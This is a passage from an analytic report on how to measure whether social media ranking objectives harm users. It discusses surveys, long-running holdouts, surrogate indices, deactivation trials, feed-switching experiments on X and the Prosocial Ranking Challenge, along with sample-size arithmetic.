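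Not all of this harm came from ranking. Of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said it had happened in direct messages, which no change to the feed's formula would prevent. The feed is more likely to have harmed people who felt worse about themselves because of others' posts, since 40.9% of them had seen such posts in the feed or in Stories, Instagram's short-lived posts. But they might have seen the same posts in a chronological feed, so this doesn't show that ranking was responsible. Meta could find out by randomly assigning people different feeds and asking them the same questions.

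Meta's public measure of harmful content is prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. CCDH contrasts the survey with a prevalence of 0.05% for hate speech on Facebook in 2021. The two figures may be compatible, because prevalence measures views and the survey measures users. If 0.05% of the posts people see are hateful, someone who sees 600 posts a week has a 26% chance of seeing at least one hateful post. This calculation shows that a tiny share of views can affect a quarter of users, but it can't confirm either figure, because the services and the definitions of hate also differ.

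Users also have far more bad experiences than they report. More than half of the teenagers in Béjar's survey had at least one bad experience within a week, while most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of users use controls, including reporting. These figures cover different users and periods, so they can't give an exact reporting rate. But if the workshop figure is roughly right for Instagram, most of the teenagers surveyed probably reported nothing.

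According to CCDH, more than half of those who felt worse about themselves closed the app, as did 39.4% of those who saw hate speech. Of the people who were bullied, 51.7% felt discouraged from posting. A log would record that someone closed the app, but not whether they were upset or had finished using it.

Outsiders can run such surveys too. The Neely Center at the University of Southern California surveys American adults about their good and bad experiences on different services and publishes the results as an index. Cunningham and colleagues write that the centre's surveys have replicated many of the platforms' internal comparisons, such as those of negative experiences with political content. Their endorsement isn't entirely independent, because the centre helped to make their workshop possible and one of them works at the same university. Companies can't suppress the index's results.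 But the centre can't assign people to different feeds, so if users of one app report more bad experiences than users of another, the cause may be the ranking, the other features or the kind of people who use each app.

### Why narrow questions move and broad ones rarely do

When Instagram tested hiding like counts, an internal study found that reports of negative social comparison, in which people feel worse about themselves after comparing themselves with others, fell by 2%, but general wellbeing did not change. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the usual pattern. As one platform put it, "a narrow scope works". A company can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, for example, but raising general wellbeing is much harder.

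Ranking controls some experiences almost directly. If engineers give nudity a larger negative weight, fewer people will say they have seen it. But wellbeing also depends on health, money, work and family, so any effect of ranking is only a small part of the total.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of users compare themselves unfavourably with others in a given week, and that this lowers each one's wellbeing by 0.3 SD. If hiding likes cuts that share to 19.6%, a 2% relative reduction, average wellbeing rises by 0.004 × 0.3 = 0.0012 SD. An experiment would need about 160,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the fall in negative comparison, and about 11 million in each for the same chance of detecting the rise in wellbeing.

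The lack of change in wellbeing therefore doesn't show that hiding likes was useless, but Instagram also can't claim that it made people happier. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes typically move measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. Satisfaction with the platform is nearly as hard to move. According to a Facebook document, such sentiment measures are "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

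An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. An average change of 1% might be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest, so a company should check the groups it has most reason to worry about, such as young teenagers. It should choose these groups before it sees the results, because with enough groups some will show a change by chance.

In a session-level survey, the platform asks people who open the app about their last visit, or about that day's recommendations as a whole. In 2023, YouTube asked people whether their homepage had shown too many "clickbait" videos or too few new topics. Platforms can use these questions to detect problems with the mix of posts that wouldn't be apparent from any single post. But a survey at the start of the next visit misses people who didn't return because their last visit was so unpleasant.

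### Objections to relying on the answers

Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in his deposition, The Straits Times reports. Surveys do have problems, though most affect some uses more than others.

Small differences in wording can change the answers. Workshop participants had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than whether it would anger others. Pew Research Center (2022) cautions that estimates of online harassment among teenagers vary with the method, and that its own questions had changed since 2018. Wording matters much less when a company compares two randomly chosen groups, because a question that inflates the answers in one group will usually inflate them in the other.

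Even in a randomized test, a company can choose a convenient question. Cunningham and colleagues say a company could try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that it can use to justify a more controversial change. A company should therefore fix its wording before a test and report the result whatever it is.

Some questions are too easy to answer positively. People rarely give anything below 4 on a five-point scale, and asking whether a post was "worth your time" doesn't separate somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. If 90% of people call each of two videos worth their time, the survey term can't help to rank them, even if one changed people's lives and the other was just pleasant. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly positive answers, from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

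Non-response is harder to fix, because a platform can randomly select whom to ask but can't control who answers. If a fifth of the people asked reply, and 25% of them have seen hate speech, the true share among everyone asked could be anywhere from 5% to 85%. Comparing random groups also helps with this problem, provided that the new objective doesn't affect who replies. If it drives away the unhappiest users, the average answer may improve because those users are no longer surveyed. A company should therefore compare response rates and how many users leave, as well as the answers.

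The most serious objection to asking users what they want is that people describe the person they would like to be. They may ask for documentaries and then watch gossip. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements partly for this reason. The Twitter audit reduces the worry somewhat, because participants judged actual tweets rather than general categories such as "news". Overall, they slightly preferred the tweets the engagement algorithm had chosen, whereas people who were only expressing high ideals might have rejected more of those tweets.

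In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts these users followed. The values in those posts matched the users' own fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that X's algorithm amplified had an average correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

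Epstein and colleagues found that people's likes and reposts fitted their stated values well, while their replies fitted them poorly. If those values were only aspirations, likes and reposts should have conflicted with them too. People often reply to posts they object to, yet X's published 2023 weights counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. This suggests that the formula may have relied too heavily on one misleading action. However, the evidence on individual engagement covers only 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say that experiments still need to test the explanation.

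People can sincerely and consistently want things that are bad for them. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform should show dieting videos to someone with an eating disorder who wants them, if research links such videos to bad outcomes. A survey about each video would only show that the person wants more. Satisfaction ratings can also mislead, because controls that do nothing may still make users more satisfied. Designers therefore need to compare survey answers with other outcomes before giving the answers much weight.

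Surveys are also a way to check a formula built from other signals. In an experiment that Northwestern University (2026) describes, researchers compared a feed that ranked very frequent posters and toxic posts lower with an engagement feed and a chronological feed. They analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The new feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

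## Retention, churn and long-running platform experiments

Churn, the opposite of retention, is the rate at which users stop coming back. A company can measure it even when users ignore its surveys. But returning to a feed for years doesn't necessarily mean that the feed is good for them.

A user who stays has shown only that they prefer the current feed to leaving, not that they prefer it to the feed another objective would have produced. A company can compare two objectives by running both at once and measuring how many users each one retains.

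### How a holdout works

To measure the effect of a new ranking formula over two years, a company can keep a randomly chosen 1% of users on the old formula and move everyone else to the new one. At the end, it compares the share of each group still using the app. Both groups have lived through the same holidays, news and rival products, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the formula. Companies also withhold many changes at once. Collis describes a Facebook holdout in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* whose members see none of the interventions under test, which lets the company measure the combined effect of many experiments.

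A launch test of a week or two may end before most of the effect has appeared. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. It reports that a ranking change on social media can take around a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily users. If half of the remaining effect appears each month, a two-week test will end with a little over a quarter of the full effect.

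A short test can also get the direction wrong if a change has a quick effect and a slower, opposing one. Suppose removing a clickbait filter immediately raises activity by 0.6% because people click more, but they also slowly lose trust in the feed. The lost trust reduces activity by an amount that grows towards 1.2%, with the remaining gap halving every six months. A two-week test would show activity up by about 0.5%. After six months the two effects would cancel out, and after two years activity would be down by about 0.5%.

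### What the long experiments found

Cunningham and colleagues collected most of the public cases in the table, and Sigerson and colleagues added the notifications case. An impression is one showing of a post.

| Change | Early result | Later result | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality terms for one group | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years | Leaked document, then a journalist's book |
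| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Recovered by three months, and above the holdout | Employee quoted in a book |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent down | Time spent up after a year | Company blog post |
| Facebook tries a mostly chronological feed, 2018 | Time spent down 3% after ten days | Still falling when the test ended | Leaked document |
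| Facebook and Instagram try mostly chronological feeds, 2020 | | Time spent down 20% and 10% on average over three months | Published paper |
| Twitter keeps a group on a chronological feed from 2016 | | About 38% fewer impressions a day | Published paper |

In the first Facebook experiment, the biggest effects came from switching off the terms aimed at clickbait and "adsfarm" content. After a month, these terms appeared to reduce activity, but in the long run they seem to have protected it. However, the two-year result comes from Jeff Horwitz's 2023 book on Facebook, and Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the size of the drop. The YouTube result is also second-hand, from an employee, Cristos Goodrow, whom John Doerr quotes in a book on setting company goals.

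The evidence on chronological feeds is firmer, because two of the three sources are published papers and all three found that people used the apps less with chronological feeds. It shows that ranking keeps people on an app. It is much weaker evidence about engagement as an objective, because the ranked feeds didn't rely on engagement alone. The experiments also measured only the people reading the feeds, not any change in what others posted.

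Reversals like Facebook's appear to be rare. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the two-week and two-month decisions matched 95% of the time. Most workshop participants didn't consider reversals a common problem and suspected that published examples exaggerate it because reversals make better stories. But a company that ran 10,000 tests a year and matched Netflix's rate would decide about 500 of them differently if it waited two months.

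The 95% is also probably too reassuring for a feed. A two-month comparison can't detect a reversal that takes a year. Teams usually stop a test early if the results are very good or very bad, so the experiments that run long enough to check are not typical. Participants thought reversals were more common in three areas, which were changes to content quality, pricing, and aggressive charging in games. A designer worried about harm to users will mostly be testing changes to content quality.

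During a long holdout, engineers often keep updating one of the two versions, so after two years the difference between the groups reflects all of those changes and may not show which one mattered. The holdout group also misses any improvements that are held back.

A company can survey the users in a holdout as well as count their visits. According to leaked documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 to compare its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general wellbeing. In a holdout test the same year, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%.

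Public studies of this kind are still scarce. The long-term outcomes that Sigerson and colleagues write about are business outcomes, and their standard example is the number of daily users after six months. The Northwestern University experiment with weekly surveys lasted only two months, and Facebook's reversal took somewhere between one month and two years to become visible.

### Predicting the long run from the short run

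Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year and can't keep them all open for two years, so they predict long-term effects from short-term ones. The simplest method uses an early reading of the same measure, such as daily visits in the first week to predict daily visits six months later. Sigerson and colleagues report that this method is often hard to improve on, at least for making the right launch decision rather than estimating the exact size of the effect.

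Susan Athey and colleagues proposed the surrogate index, which combines several short-term measures into one prediction of a long-term outcome. An analyst first uses past data to estimate how the short-term measures relate to the long-term outcome, then applies that relationship to the short-term results of a new experiment.

For example, suppose 70% of people who visited on at least five days in their first week were still using the app six months later, compared with 30% of everyone else. A new formula raises the share of frequent visitors from 40% to 45%. The predicted gain in six-month retention is 0.05 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.02, or two percentage points.

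*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method:

1. Within the experiment, nothing that affects the outcome also influenced who got the change, apart from characteristics the analyst has allowed for. Random assignment takes care of this.
2. Once the analyst knows someone's short-term behaviour and earlier characteristics, knowing whether they got the change adds no information about the long-term outcome.
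3. The relationship between short-term behaviour and the long-term outcome is the same in the past data as in the experiment.

A surrogate index can work well. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates from the index became indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Targeting by short-term revenue alone did not detectably beat the existing policy.

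The second assumption is likely to fail once a team tries to raise the surrogate itself. Suppose the team gets its extra frequent visitors by sending everyone notifications, which annoy people and lower six-month retention by five points among both frequent and infrequent visitors. The index still predicts a gain of two points, but the true effect is a loss of three. In the past data, people visited often because they liked the app, but now some of them visit because of the notifications. One workshop participant similarly said that even if engagement on day 7 predicted engagement on day 60 in earlier experiments, a team could break that relationship by sending a notification every seven days.

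The prediction can be wrong even if nobody games it. People with a lot of free time visit more in their first week and are also more likely to be around six months later, so free time explains part of the gap between 70% and 30%. If it explains half, the five extra points of frequent visitors raise retention by one point instead of two. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that hidden causes like this can lead to a "surrogate paradox", in which short-term engagement goes up while long-term retention goes down. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, methods that relied on non-experimental data often misjudged the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can't validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments.

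Another approach is to measure how quickly users learn. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied what happens at Google when people see more or fewer ads next to their search results. Their summary of the work, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), calls the effects "ads blindness" and "sightedness", meaning changes in how inclined people are to interact with the ads. To separate this learning from the immediate effect of the extra ads, an experimenter can show the same ads at the end to the group that saw more ads and to a comparison group. If the first group now clicks less than the second, its members have become less inclined to interact with ads.

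Sigerson and colleagues report that a simple exponential curve, steep at first and then flat, fitted the effects in Google's experiments well:

effect after time t = final effect × (1 − e^(−kt))

Here k is the speed of learning. Suppose the group with more ads has become 2% less likely to click after four weeks, and 3% less likely after eight. Half of the remaining effect has appeared in each four-week period, so the curve levels off at 4%. The analyst then weighs that 4% against the revenue from the extra ads. The forecast depends on the curve keeping its shape, and the learned effects on mobile phones were still growing after many weeks.

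According to Greg Linden's blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), Google found that showing fewer ads earned it less at first but more in the long run, and it cut advertising on mobile devices by half. Better measurement served both the company and its users here because annoyed users stopped clicking, which eventually cost Google money. If people put up with a worse feed and carry on as before, a long experiment won't show a similar loss.

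### Why people stay with a feed that serves them badly

People appear to use social media partly out of habit, so using it less for a while leads them to use it less afterward. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recorded how long about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers in 2020. For three weeks, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39% reduction. They still used them for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and for 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

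Habits can be good for people, so Allcott and colleagues also tested self-control. They let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits that the phone enforced and that participants usually couldn't override immediately. Although they weren't paid to use the limits, 78% kept limits that constrained them through the final weeks, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool. People willing to pay for such limits probably use the apps more than they want to.

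Using both results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no self-control problems. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how habits fade, and it comes from volunteers during the early months of the pandemic. In a later policy brief with the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

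They also warn that overuse doesn't mean social media harms people overall, since someone can use a product too much and still get a lot from it. If retention is the measure, many people who wish they used an app less will count as loyal users. An objective that strengthened their habit could raise retention, and the return-visit model described earlier would count the increase as value.

Other people stay because their friends do. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this by surveying more than 1,000 American college students, whose answers could lead to real payments. They first asked how much each student would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked the same question for the case where the other participants at the student's university were also offered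 money to quit. Finally, they asked how much the student would pay, or have to be paid, for all participants at the university to quit together.

| Average among current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when the others also have an offer | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
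| Share who would be better off if everyone quit | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user values being on TikTok at $55 if everyone else is on it, but would pay $24 for nobody to be on it. These figures imply that a user who left alone would be $79 worse off than if nobody on campus used the app. The same procedure gave a clearly positive value for the existence of smartphone map apps, so the negative value for TikTok isn't just a product of how Bursztyn and colleagues framed the questions.

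The exact shares are less certain. The plan for everyone to quit required two-thirds of a university's students to sign up, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, which suggests that doubt led the study to understate opposition to the platform. On the other hand, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that when asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform. The TikTok share is far below the 60% from the payment question. College students may also feel more pressure to join in than older people do.

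Although these results concern whether a platform should exist rather than how it should rank posts, they suggest how much worse a feed could get before anyone left. A student who needs $55 to quit TikTok for four weeks would stay even if a new objective made the feed worth $50 less to her over that time. The company could not detect that loss from the fact that she stayed.

Even a randomised comparison of retention can miss harm to users, because it only detects effects on people who are close to leaving. Suppose an app has 900 users who would never leave because their friends are on it, and 100 who are undecided. A new objective makes the feed worth $10 less to each of the 900 and $5 more to each of the 100. Retention rises because some of the undecided users now stay, but users as a whole are $8,500 worse off.

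### Why people use less of a feed that serves them well

Lower use can also mislead, as an experiment on toxic posts shows. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded what they saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began to hide rude or disrespectful text from a randomly chosen group, without telling them. Over the next six weeks, it hid about 7% of the posts, comments and replies this group would have seen, which cut the average toxicity of what they read by 73%.

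People in this group spent 9.2% less time on Facebook, or 1.3 minutes a day, and saw 27% fewer ads there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly other social media such as Reddit. Their own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, but there was no sign that people on Twitter switched to their phones instead.

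A company that ran this test would see its users move to competitors, and might conclude that hiding abuse had made the feed worse. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest instead that someone may dislike a toxic post and still be unable to resist reading the comments. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing extra for doing so.

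The same survey experiment gave only weak evidence on whether toxic posts made people worse off. Participants seemed to want more money to read further posts like a hateful one than posts like a neutral one, but profanity made no significant difference, and people found the profane post more entertaining than its milder version. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues wrote in their 2025 abstract that engagement and welfare "are not necessarily aligned", but left that claim out when they revised the abstract in May 2026. The evidence that use fell is therefore stronger than the evidence that users benefited.

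People may also leave because a service has given them what they needed, such as a good video on fixing a tap. Conversely, activity can rise when a service gets worse. Bing once deliberately made its search results less relevant for some users, who at first put more effort into refining their searches to complete the same task. They gradually lost confidence and came back less often, so in that case retention was a better guide to quality than activity.

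A holdout, a group of users kept on the old formula, helps a company separate the effects of a new formula from those of competitors and the time of year. Without one, a rise in churn from 5% to 8% in June could come from the new formula, the end of the school year or a rival's launch. If churn also rises to 8% in the holdout, the new formula is probably not the cause. If churn stays at 5% there, the new formula probably caused the rise, but people may have left because the feed annoyed them, because it no longer sustained a habit, or because they had found what they came for. To find out, the company would have to ask people who left each group why they did.

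## Experiments that measure wellbeing

An experimenter can test whether a feed makes people feel worse by taking the whole app away or by changing how it ranks posts. Only changing the ranking tests the objective directly, though people often treat the two as the same test. Someone who quits an app also gives up private messages, friends' news and notifications, and gains some free time, so if they then feel better, the ranking formula may not be the reason.

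Three invented users, with wellbeing scores out of 100, show how the tests can disagree.

| | Without the app | Current ranking | Alternative ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 56 | 56 |
| Ben | 60 | 66 | 70 |
| Cleo | 60 | 56 | 63 |

Quitting would help Ana, but this change of objective would not, so something else in the app is probably causing her trouble. Ben is better off with the app than without it, but the current objective still harms him in the sense used here, because an available alternative would leave him 4 points higher. Cleo would gain 4 points by quitting and 7 by keeping the app with a better feed.

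### What happens when people quit

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomly assigned some of 2,897 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The people who had felt worst beforehand benefited most.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, run before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 adults who used Facebook for at least 15 minutes a day and 15,585 who used Instagram that much. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Meta employees took part, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

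Before and after the experiment, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Staying off Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 SD, and staying off Instagram by 0.041 SD. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result looks significant by itself (p = 0.016), but not after correcting for the study's 61 outcomes.

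Both effects are small. On the original scale, their average is equivalent to 3.8% of people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average, so quitting Facebook had about 22% of that effect and quitting Instagram about 15%.

The effects also depend on what people did instead of using the platform. Quitting Facebook reduced time on it by 37 minutes a day but total app time by only 9 minutes, and quitting Instagram did not detectably reduce total app time. People spent the time on TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and other apps. The Instagram experiment therefore mostly compared Instagram with its rivals. If those rivals' feeds cause similar harm, the experiment would not have detected the harm they share with Instagram.

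Women aged 18 to 24 seem to have gained the most from quitting Instagram. They improved by 0.111 SD, while no other combination of age and sex showed a clear effect. But Allcott and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the differences between the four groups were just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). Quitting Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger people.

Participants in all experiments of this kind know that they have quit an app, which can bias their answers. People who have heard that social media is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to, or because they think the researchers hope so. Allcott and colleagues reduced the problem by having the control group quit for a week, so that everyone felt they were in a study about deactivation. But participants still knew how long they had been away. The six-week group also earned $125 more,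 which might have cheered some of them up. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that awareness of the experiment influenced the results.

The volunteers were unusual too. Meta showed the Facebook invitation to 10.6 million people, and fewer than 1% of them completed the experiment. All the volunteers had agreed to give up the platform for $25 a week, so people who would miss it badly are probably under-represented. The average user might gain less from quitting than these volunteers did.

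Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier randomised trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. Every estimate was an improvement, and the smallest was 0.02 SD, from a study of only 151 people who gave up Facebook. This makes it somewhat less likely that the 2025 result is a fluke, but participants in those trials also knew whether they had quit. The published record may also be incomplete, since Meta ran a deactivation study that it did not publish.

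Studies without random assignment are far more common. A 2022 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues covered 226 studies that correlated social media use with wellbeing. But when Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions, so averaging more such studies would not necessarily give a more accurate estimate.

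Harm from a platform doesn't always come from its ranking. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) found that Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health. Facebook had no news feed at the time, as Allcott and colleagues point out, so a formula for ranking a feed could not have caused the harm.

### What happens when people switch feeds

The simplest way to change only the ranking is to move people to a newest-first feed. Meta did this on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and found no detectable effect on users' political attitudes or on affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The same research programme found no such effects from removing reshared posts or from showing less content from like-minded sources. We can't tell from these results whether the changes affected users' mood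 or life satisfaction.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, included a measure of wellbeing in an experiment they ran without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on that feed for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment tested the effects of switching the algorithm off as well as on.

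| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Engagement | Up 0.14 SD | Down 0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Index of low wellbeing | Up 0.033 SD (not significant) | Up 0.010 SD (not significant) |
| Approximate 95% range for low wellbeing | −0.04 to 0.10 SD | −0.03 to 0.05 SD |

The ranges in the last row follow from the published estimates and p-values. Switching the algorithm on made people use X more without making them detectably happier or unhappier. But the data are compatible with a 0.10 SD loss of wellbeing, which is larger than the benefit of quitting Facebook in the 2025 experiment.

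Participants knew which feed they were using because they had to select the assigned feed themselves. About 15% said they hadn't stuck to it most of the time. The estimates compare participants by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, so they slightly understate the effect of actually changing feeds.

Switching the algorithm off may not undo its effects. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative political activists, and Gauthier and colleagues argue that users keep following such accounts after the algorithm is off. A chronological feed then still shows posts from accounts that the algorithm introduced. This may help explain why switching the algorithm on changed some political opinions while switching it off did not, although people who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently from those who had not. If effects on wellbeing persist in the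 same way, experiments that only switch an algorithm off will underestimate them.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A newest-first feed is only one alternative, and often a poor one. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five other rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. They chose three from entries to a competition they held and added two of their own. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election.

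Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which reordered them or replaced some before they appeared. The control group's posts passed through the same server with the same delay but came back unchanged. Participants had agreed to small changes in what they saw but didn't know which version they had, so their expectations are less of a problem here than in experiments where people quit an app.

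The five rankings were:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that software rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that contradicted party stereotypes, such as a conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
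- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political or social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of what a person saw in a day.

About 17,000 people installed the extension, and the final sample was the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week. Of these, 53% completed at least one of the two follow-up surveys, which took place just before the election and in January. People in the treatment and control groups dropped out at similar rates.

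In the table, effects on survey answers are in standard deviations and effects on time are in minutes a day. Asterisks mark results that are significant at the 5% level. The experience index combines answers to questions about good and bad experiences on the three platforms, and a lower score is worse.

| Ranking | Polarisation | Experience index | Wellbeing | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
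|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
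| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The new rankings made people slightly less polarised and gave them slightly worse experiences. The rankings had no detectable effect on wellbeing, which the surveys measured by how often people said they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives in the past two weeks.

The evidence for worse experiences is stronger than the evidence for lower polarisation, although the paper's title highlights the fall in polarisation. The fall in the experience index is about 3.2 times its standard error, compared with about 2.3 times for polarisation. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes. After a strict correction for ten tests, the fall in the experience index would still be significant, but the fall in polarisation would not.

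Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of that fall. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news upsets people, that posts contradicting their preconceptions can be unpleasant, and that posts from strangers may displace ones they value. The last explanation can't be complete, because Diverse Approval also added posts from outside sources and barely changed the index. The index can't show whether people had more bad experiences or fewer good ones. Stray and colleagues had registered meaningful connections and other experiences as separate outcomes, but reported them together.

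Challenging Stereotypes is the clearest case of engagement and user experience moving in opposite directions. People who were shown this ranking liked, shared and otherwise engaged with posts roughly 11% more often, but their experiences got worse. With Diverse Approval, engagement fell by roughly 9% and experiences did not detectably change. A company that approved launches by engagement alone would have chosen Challenging Stereotypes and rejected Diverse Approval.

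The published figures for time across all five rankings are within 0.001 of a minute of the separate figures for the two bridging rankings combined, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. A simple average of the five rows gives smaller changes: about 0.29 minutes less on Facebook, 0.13 more on X and 0.12 less on Reddit. The figures for each ranking are therefore safer to use than the total. Some of the extra time on X could also have come from people switching from phones to computers, which the extension couldn't detect.

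The polarisation result has some outside support. According to Stray and colleagues, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts down people's feeds on X. After ten days, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties had narrowed by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge it narrowed by about 1.5 points, although that part of the index was not significant by itself. Both teams changed feeds in ways meant to reduce hostility, whereas Meta's chronological feeds reordered posts regardless of tone, which may be why Meta found no effect.

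The experiment was also a milder test than its length suggests. Three of the rankings started in October and reached Facebook only about a week before the first follow-up survey began. The results average that survey with the one in January, so they may not show the full effect of using a new feed for months. The server also mostly rearranged posts that the platforms had already selected under their existing objectives.

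### How many people a test needs

Changes in ranking seldom affect wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to measure, according to Cunningham and colleagues. To compare two equal groups, an experimenter needs approximately this many people in each:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people required.

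| True effect | People per group | If baseline answers correlate 0.7 with later ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 SD (average psychological treatment) | 215 | 110 |
| 0.06 SD (quitting Facebook) | 4,400 | 2,200 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 3,200 |
| 0.027 SD (polarisation in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge) | 21,500 | 11,000 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 80,000 |

The last column shows how much it helps to ask people the same questions before the experiment. Someone who was cheerful in August will probably be fairly cheerful in January whatever their feed shows them, so taking the earlier answer into account removes much of the variation unrelated to the feed. If the two answers have a correlation of r, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − r². The correlation of 0.7 used here is only an illustration.

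A trial with 151 people, split evenly, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.46 SD, which is much larger than the effect of the average psychological treatment. A null result from such a trial is therefore only weak evidence against smaller effects.

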